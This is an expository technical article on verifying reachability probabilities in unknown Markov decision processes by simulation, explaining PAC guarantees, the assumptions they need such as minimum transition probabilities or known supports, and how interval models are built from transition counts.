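# Verifying Reachability in Unknown Markov Decision Processes by Simulation: What PAC Guarantees Cover and Assume

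## Unknown decision processes, reachability and what a PAC guarantee says

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system in which choices and chance together determine what happens next. Engineers use MDPs to describe robots, communication protocols, power management and much else. A basic question about any MDP is how likely the system is ever to reach a given set of states, such as a robot's destination or a crash. Software can calculate the answer when every probability in the model is known. Often the probabilities are unknown, because nobody can say exactly how often a wheel slips or a network drops a message, but the system (or a good simulator of it) can still run many times. Statistical model checking (SMC) means checking a property by simulating the system and drawing statistical conclusions from the runs.

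The strongest conclusions of this kind are probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees. A PAC guarantee gives the unknown probability to within a stated precision, using a procedure whose probability of error is below a stated limit.

### States, actions and policies

An MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. Each state has at least one available action, and each pair of a state and an available action has a fixed probability distribution over next states. The distribution cannot change over time or depend on how the system reached the state. The support of a pair is the set of next states with nonzero probability.

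A four-state MDP is enough for most illustrations. The system starts in s0, which has two actions. "Direct" leads to the goal with probability 0.90 and to a pit with probability 0.10. "Detour" always leads to s1. In s1, "go" leads to the goal with probability 0.95 and to the pit with probability 0.05, while "back" returns to s0. The goal and the pit are absorbing, meaning the system never leaves them.

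A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. (Other names in the literature are strategy, scheduler and controller.) Fixing a policy removes all choice and leaves a Markov chain, a system that moves by chance alone. With two actions in each of two states, the example has four policies:

| Choice in s0 | Choice in s1 | Reaches the goal | Hits the pit | Loops forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
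| direct | go | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| direct | back | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| detour | go | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| detour | back | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A policy may also choose actions at random or take the whole history into account, for instance by going back and forth between s0 and s1 five times before leaving. In the example, no such policy can do better than 0.95. Every run leaves the loop between s0 and s1 through "direct", leaves it through "go" or never leaves it, so the chance of reaching the goal is always a weighted average of 0.90, 0.95 and 0. In general, some policy with one fixed action per state always attains the highest probability of reaching the target, as Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) recall in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*. The highest probability from the start state is called the reachability value, and here it is 0.95.

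A run is a sequence of states and actions, such as s0, detour, s1, back, s0, direct, goal. A simulator produces runs. It starts in s0, shows the current state and the available actions, accepts a choice and draws the next state from the hidden distribution. It also allows a reset to s0 at any time. The MDP is unknown because the simulator shows outcomes but not probabilities such as 0.90 and 0.95. The simulator always shows the full current state, so this setting excludes systems whose sensors show only part of it.

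Reachability has no deadline. A run succeeds if it visits the target after any finite number of steps, and fails only if it never does. This makes reachability hard to sample, because every simulation has to stop at some point. After watching the "detour, back" policy go round ten thousand times, an observer has seen neither a success nor, strictly speaking, a failure. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that PAC guarantees are fairly easy to obtain with a step limit or discounted rewards, because the unseen remainder of a long run can then change the answer only slightly. Without either, the methods have to be more complex.

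Discounting, which is standard in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning that trains policies by trial and error), does not solve the problem, because it can change which policy is optimal. Under discounting, reaching the target at step k earns γ^k, for some factor γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, "direct" earns 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the detour earns 0.95 × 0.9² ≈ 0.77, so the discounted optimum is "direct", which falls into the pit twice as often. Any γ above about 0.947 fixes this example, but there is no general fix. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Alur and colleagues that no translation of reachability into discounted rewards preserves optimal, or even near-optimal, policies.

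### Best policy, worst policy, given policy

The highest probability with which any policy can reach the goal in the example is 0.95. Designers want to know this value before they have a controller. The lower bound is usually more useful to them than the upper bound. If sampling shows that the value is at least 0.93, then some policy reaches the goal with probability 0.93 or more. The upper bound can show that a specification is impossible to meet. If the specification requires 0.97 and the value is at most 0.96, no controller can meet it, and the system itself has to change.

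The worst case is the highest probability, under any policy, of reaching the target, which here is normally a failure state. For the pit, that probability is 0.10. The worst case matters when somebody or something else makes the choices (a user, an opponent, an operating system's scheduler) or when the policy is likely to change after the check. In *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes*, Henriques, Martins and colleagues (2012) asked whether the probability of bad behaviour stays below a threshold under every policy, and reduced that to a search for the policy that makes bad behaviour most likely.

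Only an upper bound on the worst case gives any assurance here. A lower bound provides a counterexample, a policy shown to hit the pit too often. That is useful for debugging, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Someone who tried only "detour, go" would measure 0.05 and miss the 0.10. Henriques and colleagues held that repeating their search makes a favourable answer trustworthy to any desired confidence. That seems too optimistic, because Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, quote later work according to which the search need not converge to the true optimum. Brázdil and colleagues raise a similar objection to tools that draw many policies at random and measure each one. Such tools give a lower bound on the maximum but no upper bound.

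The two questions call for the same calculation. Verification looks for the worst case and optimisation for the best, but Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*, observe that they are mathematically dual, so one algorithm serves for both. The highest probability of hitting the pit is simply a reachability value with the pit as its target. (The lowest probability of reaching the goal, which is 0 in the example because of the loop, needs a minimum where the usual definition has a maximum. The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues covers this case as well, since it handles games in which one player maximises and another minimises.)

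Often, though, a controller already exists, and the question is how that one policy behaves. The system is then a Markov chain, and the aim is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal or an upper bound on the probability of hitting the pit. Results for the best and worst policies are of limited help here. Some policy reaches the goal with probability 0.95, but the given policy may loop forever. The worst-case bound of 0.10 for the pit applies to every policy, but it is twice the true probability for "detour, go". A safe policy can also fail to reach the goal: "detour, back" never touches the pit and never reaches the goal. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) study how to check a given policy in the strict case where it must reach the target with probability 1. They start from the observation that, however many sampled runs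 succeed, there may still be a run that never reaches the target.

### What ε and δ mean

A procedure receives a precision ε and an error probability δ, runs simulations and returns two numbers, l and u, meant to bound the reachability value V. It is PAC if, for every MDP within its assumptions, every target set and every positive ε and δ, it has probability at least 1 − δ of stopping with l ≤ V ≤ u and u − l < ε.

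This is essentially the definition of Brázdil and colleagues. Some authors instead require a single number within ε of V, and the midpoint of an interval narrower than 2ε meets that requirement. Notation also varies. Kueffner and colleagues write γ for 1 − δ, and other authors call δ the "confidence" even where it is the probability of error.

In the example with ε = 0.05, the interval [0.93, 0.97] would be a correct answer. The interval [0.90, 0.94] would be an error, even though it only narrowly misses the true probability.

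The probability 1 − δ is over the transitions the simulator draws, which vary between executions of the procedure while the MDP and V stay fixed. If we run the whole procedure 1,000 times from scratch on the four-state example with δ = 0.05, on average at most 50 executions will return a wrong interval or fail to return one. Reducing δ requires more simulation but does not affect how often the system falls into the pit, so "go" remains just as dangerous.

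Kueffner and colleagues explain the difference with the task of picking, from several coins, the one most likely to land heads. Someone who knows every coin's bias can pick the right coin and state the odds, but may still lose the toss. Someone who doesn't know the biases has a second kind of uncertainty, which shrinks with practice tosses. After 400 heads in 1,000 tosses, for example, the coin's bias very likely lies between 0.3 and 0.5. V corresponds to the bias, and δ bounds the probability that the interval misses it.

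δ limits how often the procedure gives a wrong answer, which is easy to confuse with the probability that one particular finished answer is wrong. In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, a founding paper of the field from 2002, Younes and Simmons first introduce their error limit β correctly, as the largest acceptable probability of accepting a property that is false. They later write it as the probability that the property is false given that the test has accepted it. If a company screens 1,000 controllers with β = 0.05, and 10 meet a safety requirement while 990 clearly do not, up to about 50 of the bad ones may pass, alongside at most 10 good ones. Most of the controllers that pass could then be bad, even though the test respected its error limit. The probability that a controller that passed is good also depends on how common good controllers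 were among those screened.

One can fix ε in advance and simulate until the interval is narrow enough, or stop when time runs out and report the width reached. Ashok and colleagues prove that whenever their algorithm stops, it returns an interval that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, though its width ε′ is known only at the end. They also prove that, for any ε chosen beforehand, some schedule of simulations brings the width below ε. That schedule requires an infeasible number of simulations, and they regard it as mostly of theoretical interest, so the first result is the useful one in practice.

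That version allows ε′ to equal 1, and the interval [0, 1] contains every probability. "Correct with 99% confidence" is therefore uninformative unless the interval's width is also given. Agarwal and colleagues require more of an "anytime" algorithm. It must be able to report its current estimate and imprecision at every step, and the imprecision must shrink to zero in the limit.

Papers on reinforcement learning often state the PAC guarantee for a policy rather than a value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy reaches the target with a probability within ε of the best possible. In the example with ε = 0.06, the policy that always takes "direct" meets this bound because 0.90 is within 0.06 of 0.95, yet it doubles the chance of ending in the pit. An ε that is small relative to the success probability can be large relative to the failure probability, which is what people tend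 to care about in a safety case.

### Other properties as reachability

Reachability covers more properties than it seems to. The simplest example is avoidance. A run avoids the pit exactly when it does not reach it, so under any one policy the two probabilities sum to 1. Since the highest probability of reaching the pit over all policies is 0.10, the lowest probability of avoiding it is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. Avoiding the pit is different from reaching some state other than the pit, which the system does in s0 before taking a step. A requirement to reach the goal without passing through certain forbidden states also becomes a reachability property if one makes those states absorbing and considers reachability of the goal in the altered MDP.

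The probability of reaching the goal within k steps can be calculated as ordinary reachability in a larger MDP. Each state of the larger MDP also records the number of steps left, and the system halts when that number reaches zero, so there are k + 1 copies of each original state. The best action may now depend on the number of steps left. In s0 with one step left, the best action is "direct", which reaches the goal with probability 0.90. With two or more steps left, it is "detour", followed by "go", which reaches the goal with probability 0.95. All copies of a state share the same transition probabilities, so the larger MDP requires more computation but no additional estimates.

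The most far-reaching reduction concerns linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for requirements on whole runs, such as "visit the charging station again and again" or "every request eventually gets a reply". One first pairs each state of the MDP with the state of an automaton that tracks the run's progress on the requirement. One then finds the set X of paired states from which some policy can meet the requirement with probability 1. The highest probability of meeting the requirement equals the highest probability of reaching X. Palasamudram and colleagues give this as their reason for concentrating on reachability. They add a fact important for unknown systems: X depends only on which transitions are possible (the support), not on their exact probabilities.

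The four-state example shows how strong that dependence is. Suppose the requirement is to visit s1 infinitely often. A policy can do this with certainty from s0 and s1 by looping, so X consists of those two states and the value is 1. Changing the 0.95 to 0.60 would change neither X nor the value. But if "back" led to the pit with probability one in a million, a policy that looped forever would eventually enter the pit with probability 1, so X would be empty and the value would be 0. A million simulated uses of "back" would still have a 37% chance of missing that transition. Guarantees without a step limit therefore need some knowledge from outside the data, typically the support itself or a lower bound, p_min, on every nonzero transition probability.

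### How SMC came to unbounded reachability

SMC began with easier problems. Younes and Simmons combined simulation with a hypothesis test and needed only the ability to generate sample runs, but they gave every property a time limit so that every simulation could end. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the first method for properties without a limit followed a few years later and proved incorrect. When Legay and Delahaye surveyed the field in *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), its methods still applied only to systems without choices, and they knew of no technique for unbounded properties of black-box systems. (By "black box" they meant a fixed stock of recorded runs with no way to make more, which is stricter than current usage.) Henriques and colleagues extended SMC to MDPs in 2012 but kept the step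 limit. In 2014 two groups obtained PAC guarantees for MDPs without one. One method required the mixing time, roughly how long the process takes to settle into its long-run behaviour, which is at least as hard to compute as the answer. The other, an early version of the work of Brázdil and colleagues, required more simulation than anyone could carry out. Daca and colleagues then showed that p_min is enough for Markov chains if one watches each run for evidence that it has entered a region it cannot leave. Ashok and colleagues extended that idea to MDPs in 2019, which produced the first practical algorithm.

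The purpose of SMC changed as it moved from Markov chains to MDPs. With Markov chains, as Kueffner and colleagues remark, the model is usually available but too large to solve exactly, and sampling from it takes little computation, so SMC is used for its speed. With MDPs, SMC is usually used because the probabilities are unknown, and simulating the system tends to take a lot of time or resources, so the aim is to use few samples.

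## What must be assumed before simulation can support a guarantee

Two very small MDPs are enough to prove that guarantees without a step limit need knowledge from outside the data.

### Two systems that look the same

Two MDPs each have a state s with a single action, "wait", and an absorbing goal. In the leaky MDP, "wait" leads to the goal with probability q = 10⁻⁶ and otherwise back to s. In the sealed MDP, "wait" always leads back to s. From s, the leaky MDP eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, because the chance of missing it n times in a row, (1 − q)^n, shrinks to zero as n grows. The sealed MDP reaches it with probability 0, although its transition probabilities differ from those of the leaky MDP by only one in a million.

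After 100,000 waits in the leaky MDP, the probability that the goal is still unseen is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 0.90. In that case, the data consist of 100,000 returns to s, the same data the sealed MDP always produces.

Suppose a PAC procedure worked for both systems with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 and never took more than 100,000 samples. On the sealed MDP, at least 95% of its executions would have to return an interval that contains 0. Such an interval would be narrower than 0.1, so it could not contain 1. The leaky MDP produces the same samples as the sealed one with probability 0.90, and the procedure returns the same answers when given the same samples. It would therefore be wrong on the leaky MDP with probability at least 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86, although δ allows at most 0.05.

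Taking more samples does not help. Both MDPs have two states and one action, so a sample count N that depends only on the numbers of states and actions, ε and δ is the same for both, and a small enough q always brings (1 − q)^N, the probability that every sample returns to s, close to 1. Letting the procedure choose when to stop based on its samples doesn't help either. On the sealed MDP, it must stop after some number of returns to s. If q is far below one over that number, the other MDP will probably produce the same samples, and the procedure will wrongly give the same answer.

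This obstacle affects only the upper bound, though. If 930 of 1,000 runs under some policy reach the goal within 50 steps, a standard bound puts the policy's chance of doing so at 0.89 or more (with 95% confidence). Its chance of ever reaching the goal is at least as high, and this lower bound needs no assumption about rare transitions. An upper bound below 1 does need such an assumption, because a state that seems cut off from the goal might have an unobserved transition that eventually leads there. A claim that failure is unlikely relies on an upper bound on the chance of reaching a failure state, so it depends on knowledge from outside the simulation.

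In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved the general result that a goal written in linear temporal logic (LTL) is PAC-learnable exactly when some fixed number of initial steps always settles whether a run satisfies the goal. "Stay on the charger for the next 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the pit" do not.

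Their proof concerns finding a good policy, which can be impossible even when the value is obvious. In their example, a state has two actions. One leads to a good state with probability p, the other leads to a bad state with probability p, and otherwise both leave the state unchanged. A second MDP swaps the two actions. The value is 1 in both MDPs, but until a learner has seen an action leave the initial state, it can only guess which action to repeat. Yang and colleagues show that any learner with error probability at most δ on both MDPs needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.05 and p = 10⁻⁶ that is 2.3 million, and the number grows without limit as p approaches 0. When they ran existing learning algorithms on this pair with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the algorithms needed more samples for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy as p got smaller. Since p is unknown in practice,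 a learner can't tell from the number of samples taken so far how close it is to the right answer.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar theorem for safety goals. No sample count set independently of the transition probabilities is enough for a PAC guarantee, however fast it grows with the size of the MDP. They also showed that accurate estimates of these probabilities are not sufficient, because for any tolerance, however small, there is an MDP and a copy with every transition probability within that tolerance, such that the best policy for the copy succeeds with probability 0 in the original. With discounted rewards, by contrast, a policy that is optimal for a close enough estimate is nearly optimal in the real system.

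### Four kinds of access

Kueffner and colleagues distinguish how a learner obtains samples from what it knows about the transitions. Better access to samples reduces the number needed, but it cannot replace knowledge of the transitions. The theorem of Yang and colleagues holds even when the learner has the strongest kind of access, where it can choose any state and action and sample a next state.

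That kind of access requires a simulator that can start in any state, which is possible with some software but not with most physical systems. It makes a large difference when parts of the system are hard to reach. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, describe a chain in which each step moves forward with probability p and otherwise returns to the start. With p = 0.1, a run needs about 111,000 steps on average to get five states along, while a simulator with this access can start there directly.

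Most work on SMC for MDPs assumes that simulations begin in the start state and can be reset at any time. States that no policy can reach from the start never appear in the data, but they don't affect the value either. States that are hard to reach have little effect. If the simulations cover m states poorly, and no policy enters any one of them with probability above η, then not knowing how these m states behave can change the value by at most mη. Svoboda and colleagues use this idea to decide when to stop exploring.

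A single run with no reset permits much less. In the four-state example from the previous section, a learner can sample "detour" and "back" any number of times by going round the loop. The first use of "direct" or "go" ends in the goal or the pit, after which the run provides no new information. One outcome is not enough to estimate a probability of 0.90 or 0.95. A single run is enough only if the learner can always get back to the states it still has to sample.

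A learner with a fixed data set cannot collect more samples where it is uncertain. If the data came from a robot that always took "detour, go", they support a good estimate for that policy. But they contain nothing about "direct", which might lead to the goal every time, so the upper bound on the reachability value stays at 1. Kueffner and colleagues note that data from an existing policy can still support the weaker guarantee that a new policy improves on the old one.

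### Knowing p_min or the support

The most common remedy is to assume a known lower bound, p_min, on the nonzero transition probabilities. After n samples of a state-action pair, any particular successor is still unseen with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n. In the four-state example, p_min is 0.05, and 59 samples bring this probability below 0.05. For the two waiting systems, someone who knows that p_min is at least 10⁻⁶ can declare the system sealed after about 3 million waits without a success, with an error probability of at most 0.05. Knowing p_min therefore makes a guarantee possible and lets us calculate, before the first run, how many samples are enough.

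Ashok and colleagues consider p_min a light assumption in many realistic cases. Chemists usually have bounds on the reaction rates in their systems. In models written for PRISM, a widely used model checker, the probabilities are written in the source text, so a lower bound can be found without generating any states. In both cases, somebody already knows a lot about the mechanism. For a physical robot, assuming p_min = 10⁻⁴ means assuming that no action has any outcome, harmful or not, with a chance below one in 10,000. People often run safety checks to find out whether such outcomes exist.

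Overestimating p_min invalidates the guarantee, and the error does not show in the data. Suppose an engineer believes p_min is 10⁻⁵ when the leaky system's q is really 10⁻⁶. About 300,000 waits then seem enough to declare the system sealed with a 5% chance of error, but the probability that the leak is still unseen after that many waits is 0.74. Palasamudram and colleagues regard p_min as typically unknown and have their algorithm guess smaller and smaller values in stages.

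The alternative is to know the support, the list of possible next states. Knowing the support is enough to tell the leaky MDP from the sealed one before any sampling, and also to tell apart the pair used by Yang and colleagues. The support often follows from the system's design. For example, a message either arrives or gets lost, and a robot on a grid can only move to a neighbouring cell. But an error in the list can make the value appear to be 0 when it is 1, if the list omits the leak, or 1 when it is 0, if the list includes a leak that does not exist.

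Knowing the support makes a guarantee possible but does not limit the number of samples in advance. Suppose "wait" leads from s to the goal with probability q and to a pit with probability 2q, or the other way round. The support is the same in both cases, but the values are 1/3 and 2/3, and a run provides no evidence about which case holds until it leaves s. A procedure that knows the support can keep sampling, because every run will eventually leave s. It will finish with probability 1, but without a lower bound on q, we cannot bound the number of samples it will need.

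The literature calls a system a black box if its support is unknown and a grey box if it is known, but definitions differ in detail. For Kueffner and colleagues, a grey box comes with the full support and needs no p_min. Ashok and colleagues assume p_min in both settings, and their grey box adds only the number of possible successors of each state-action pair. Even this number can save samples. For example, "Direct" has two successors, so a learner given this number can stop looking for more once both the goal and the pit have appeared, which takes about ten samples on average instead of 59. For black boxes, Kueffner and colleagues reserve part of the allowed error for learning the support from samples, using p_min, and then treat the system as a grey box.

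### Knowing how long success takes

Other methods assume a limit on time instead of probability. If nearly all the runs that ever reach the target do so within T steps, a simulation can stop after T steps, and the problem becomes one of reaching the target within T steps. There are several ways to make "nearly all" precise.

*Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) uses the ε-state value mixing time. For a given policy, this is the smallest t such that, from every state, the probability of success within t steps is within ε of the probability of success at any time. It differs from the usual mixing time, which concerns settling into long-run behaviour. Let T be the ε-state value mixing time of the optimal policy, or an upper bound on it. Given T, the algorithm finds a policy whose success probability is within 3ε of the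 optimum, in a number of steps polynomial in T, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ.

Ashok and colleagues list further requirements of the algorithm. It needs the number of states, must be able to restart simulations in states other than the start, and returns a policy only after sampling every state often enough. In an eight-state example with T = 15 and a precision of 0.01, this sampling took 274,968 steps, although the policy was already optimal by step 204,468. Fu and Topcu write that the learner has identified the graph of possible transitions once it has sampled every state sufficiently. That is doubtful, since sampling can miss a rare enough transition, and later papers list knowledge of the graph as one of the method's assumptions. Missing a transition matters more for complex temporal goals than for plain reachability with a known target, where a very rare transition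 has little effect within T steps.

Bounds on the mixing time that hold for every MDP of a given size are exponential in that size. Fu and Topcu suggest starting with T = 1 and raising it step by step. The resulting policies eventually become good, but nothing in the data shows when T is large enough. In the leaky system, success looks impossible both within 1,000 steps and within 2,000 steps.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) drops the requirements about the graph and about restarting elsewhere. Its algorithm needs only runs from the start state and the ε-recurrence time. Every run of a finite Markov chain ends up in a bottom component, a set of states that the chain cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. The ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 −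 ε, a run of length T visits every state of some bottom component twice. For an MDP, it is the largest such value over all policies with one fixed action per state.

For a single Markov chain, knowing this number is enough to use a very simple method, which simulates runs of length T, checks which component each run seems to have settled in, and reports the fraction that settled successfully. With ε = δ = 0.05, 738 runs are enough for an answer within 0.10. This holds for a chain of any size, because a more difficult chain requires longer runs, not more of them. For MDPs, the sample count is polynomial in T and the other inputs. In a test with 12 states, four actions and a recurrence time of 19, the algorithm ran for about 40 minutes.

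A designer may know from experience that a machine always settles within a few seconds under any controller. Without such knowledge, one can derive a bound on the recurrence time from p_min, but the bound can be enormous. For the four-state example with ε = 0.05, the formula of Perez and colleagues gives about 4.7 million steps, while the true recurrence time is 3.

Svoboda and colleagues let the user freely choose a limit ℓ on a policy's expected conditional distance. Despite its name, this distance is the average number of steps to reach the target over all runs, with runs that never reach it counted as 0. The algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best among policies whose distance is at most ℓ. If some optimal policy meets the limit, this is the ordinary PAC guarantee. If ℓ is too small for that, the guarantee still holds, but only relative to the smaller set of policies that meet the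 limit.

Here are the four numerical quantities for the examples so far, with ε = 0.05 where it matters:

| | Four-state MDP | Leaky MDP | Sealed MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_min | 0.05 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| State value mixing time of the optimal policy (steps) | 2 | 3.0 million | 0 |
| Recurrence time (steps) | 3 | 3.0 million | 1 |
| Smallest expected conditional distance of an optimal policy (steps) | 1.9 | 1 million | 0 |

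A limit of 1,000 steps on the mixing time or the recurrence time excludes the leaky MDP. A limit of 1,000 on the expected conditional distance instead restricts which policies are considered. Svoboda and colleagues allow a policy to give up at any time, so a policy for the leaky MDP can meet this limit by waiting about 45,000 steps and then stopping, but it succeeds with a probability of only about 0.04. With ε = 0.05, giving up at once is therefore an acceptable answer for both systems, and the learner no longer has to tell them apart.

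This suits tasks in which late success is worthless, but it is less suitable for ruling out failures. If the pit were the target, the result would cover only policies that fall in soon, so a hazard that takes a million steps to appear would not count.

Svoboda and colleagues also prove that the number of samples must grow with the distance. In their construction, a run takes ℓ − 1 steps on average to reach a state with two actions, one leading to the target and the other to a trap. Until a learner reaches that state, it can only guess which action is right. For ℓ = 1 million, any learner has at least a 5% chance of proposing a wrong policy at least 450,000 times. The argument assumes that runs begin at the start state, since a learner that could sample the two-action state directly would need to do so only once. The number of samples their own algorithm needs grows with the cube of ℓ, so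 the lower bound does not rule out a more efficient algorithm.

### Ergodicity and resets

Work on reinforcement learning often assumes that the system is ergodic. An ergodic Markov chain can get from any state to any other, and its long-run averages do not depend on where it starts. This assumption is too strong to be useful for reachability, because a finite ergodic chain reaches every nonempty target with probability 1, whether the target is the goal or a pit the system should avoid. To see this, let n be the number of states, and let c be the smallest probability, over all starting states, of reaching the target within n steps. Since every state has a path to the target, c is positive. The probability of missing the target for kn steps is at most (1 − c)^k, which goes to zero as k grows.

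In an ergodic chain, the interesting questions that remain are how soon or how often the chain visits a state, and which of two states it visits first. Whether it reaches a goal before a pit becomes a reachability question again if the pit is made absorbing, but the chain is then no longer ergodic, because no path leads from the pit to the goal. Any system that can fail irreversibly is non-ergodic for the same reason.

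Learners need repeated attempts, which resets provide. If each attempt ends after finitely many steps and the next begins at s0, the learner keeps returning to s0 forever, even though the MDP has two absorbing states. However, the learner must count each attempt separately. The policy "direct" reaches the goal in 90% of attempts, but it would reach the goal with probability 1 if all attempts were counted as a single run, because each fall into the pit would lead to another attempt.

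Some guarantees do need ergodicity. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) start from a trained policy in an unknown, possibly continuous environment. They learn a small discrete model of the environment and a simplified ("distilled") version of the policy that runs in both. They check the model by measuring its average error in predicting transitions, weighting each state by the share of time the policy spends there in the long run. These shares form the policy's stationary distribution. Ergodicity ensures that exactly one such distribution exists and that a long run approaches it from any starting state. They justify the assumption by citing a result that every episodic learning process, meaning one with resets, is ergodic. Without ergodicity, their guarantees hold only inside bottom components.

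Their PAC statement is about this average error. With precision and error probability both set to 0.05, their formula gives 877 steps. The formula has no term for how quickly the process approaches its stationary distribution, so it fits independent draws from that distribution better than consecutive steps of one run, which can stay similar for a long time.

The result also provides little information about unbounded reachability. Delgrange and colleagues bound the average difference in *discounted* reachability between the real system and the model by roughly γL/(1 − γ), where L is the measured prediction error. With γ = 0.99 and L = 0.01, the bound is 0.99, which is almost uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. As γ approaches 1, discounted reachability approaches ordinary reachability, and the bound grows without limit. Their bounds for individual states are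 weaker for states the policy visits less often, and states on the way to a rare failure are usually among the least visited.

### Finite, unchanging and fully observed

All the methods for unbounded reachability described here also rely on the finite set of states in the definition of an MDP. In a finite system, a run that always has a path to the target reaches it with probability 1. In an infinite system it may not, even if p_min is large. For example, a walk on the numbers 0, 1, 2, ... that moves up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4 always has a path to 0, but if it starts at 1, it reaches 0 with probability only 2/3. The states of a continuous system can be grouped into finitely many regions, but the bounds must then include the error this introduces, as Kueffner and colleagues point out.

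The transition probabilities must also stay the same throughout. If a wheel wears down during the tests, the counts describe a mixture of new and worn wheels and may fit neither. Updating the simulator between batches of runs has the same effect. (Whether the simulator's probabilities match those of the real machine is a separate question.)

Finally, the learner must see the full state. Suppose a robot can try to climb a step any number of times. In half of all runs its motor works and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. In the other half the motor stays jammed for the whole run, and the simulator does not show this. A tester who allows up to ten attempts per run and pools the results will find that about 8% of attempts succeed. In an MDP with that success rate, a robot that keeps trying climbs the step with probability 1. The true probability is 0.5, and more runs would only make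 the tester more confident in the wrong answer. Including the motor's condition in the state would correct the model, if the simulator can report it.

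## Building a partial model from transition counts

A guarantee about the reachability value depends on claims about single transitions, such as the claim that "go" leads to the goal with probability at least 0.92. The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues bases these claims on counts. Each time a simulation takes action a in state s and arrives in state t, the algorithm adds one to a counter for the triple (s, a, t). The partial model consists of the states and transitions seen so far, along with the counts and the resulting bounds on the transition probabilities.

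The early algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues kept only a few numbers per state-action pair, which takes less memory than storing transition counts, though the difference is small if each action has few successors. Counts make far better use of the samples. Ashok and colleagues give an example in which an action leads to the target or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each. With an error tolerance of 0.1, the early algorithm needs more than a billion steps before it can change any bound. With counts, five tries can be enough to change one. If four of them end in the dead end, the lower bound on the probability of the dead end is 0.32, so the upper bound on the probability of reaching the target is 0.68.

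### Lower estimates from frequencies

Suppose that in the four-state example the simulations try "go" 1,000 times and reach the goal 948 times and the pit 52 times. The frequency 0.948 is close to the true probability of 0.95, but a frequency alone gives no guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far it is likely to stray. If an event has probability p and occurs k times in n independent tries, then

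Pr(k/n − p ≥ c) ≤ exp(−2nc²).

Let δ_T be the error probability we allow for this one transition. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ_T and solving for c gives

c = √(ln(1/δ_T) / (2n)).

The lower estimate is k/n − c, or 0 if that is negative. It exceeds the true probability p with probability at most δ_T. Halving the margin c takes four times as many tries.

### Dividing the error probability

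The lower estimates must all be correct at once. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities (the union bound), so it is enough to divide the total δ among all the transitions. But in a black box nobody knows how many transitions there are. This is where Ashok and colleagues use p_min. The probabilities of a pair's successors sum to 1 and each is at least p_min, so no pair has more than 1/p_min successors. They therefore set

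δ_T = δ · p_min / (number of state-action pairs).

The four-state example has six pairs: "direct", "detour", "go", "back" and the single action available in each of the two absorbing states. With p_min = 0.05, each pair could have up to 20 successors, so the algorithm budgets for 120 transitions although the MDP has only eight. With δ = 0.05, δ_T is 0.05/120, or about 0.00042. The estimates for "go" are then as follows:

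| | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Times in the goal | 948 | 9,480 |
| Times in the pit | 52 | 520 |
| Margin c | 0.062 | 0.020 |
| Lower estimate for the goal | 0.886 | 0.928 |
| Lower estimate for the pit | 0 | 0.032 |

After 1,000 tries, the system has fallen into the pit 52 times, a frequency of 0.052. These falls prove that the probability is positive, but the lower estimate is still 0 because the margin of 0.062 is larger than the frequency.

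Budgeting for 112 transitions that don't exist widens the margin only modestly, because the margin depends on δ_T through the square root of a logarithm. Lowering p_min from 0.05 to 0.0001 makes δ_T 500 times smaller but widens the margin by only 34%.

The number of state-action pairs may also be unknown at the start. Ashok and colleagues divide the error probability using the number discovered so far, which depends on the samples. For learning the support of a system of unknown size, Kueffner and colleagues suggest fixing the division in advance, such as half of the allowed error probability for the first 1,000 states, a quarter for the next 1,000 and so on. They also report that a bug in the original program of Ashok and colleagues caused it to divide the error probability incorrectly. The bug does not affect the proofs, but it makes the 2019 experimental results only a rough guide to what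 the algorithm can achieve with its full guarantee.

All these estimates are valid for a single look at the data, and a procedure that looks repeatedly has to divide δ further.

### From estimates to an interval MDP

After 10,000 tries of "go", the lower estimates for the goal and the pit add up to about 0.96. The remaining 0.04 could belong to the goal, to the pit or to a successor that has not appeared yet. The data therefore fit many different MDPs. An interval MDP gives each transition a lower and an upper limit instead of a single probability, and it represents every ordinary MDP within those limits. The upper limit for each successor is 1 minus the lower estimates of the others, so the goal's probability is between 0.928 and 0.968 and the pit's is between 0.032 and 0.072. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the goal and the pit cannot both be at their upper limits.

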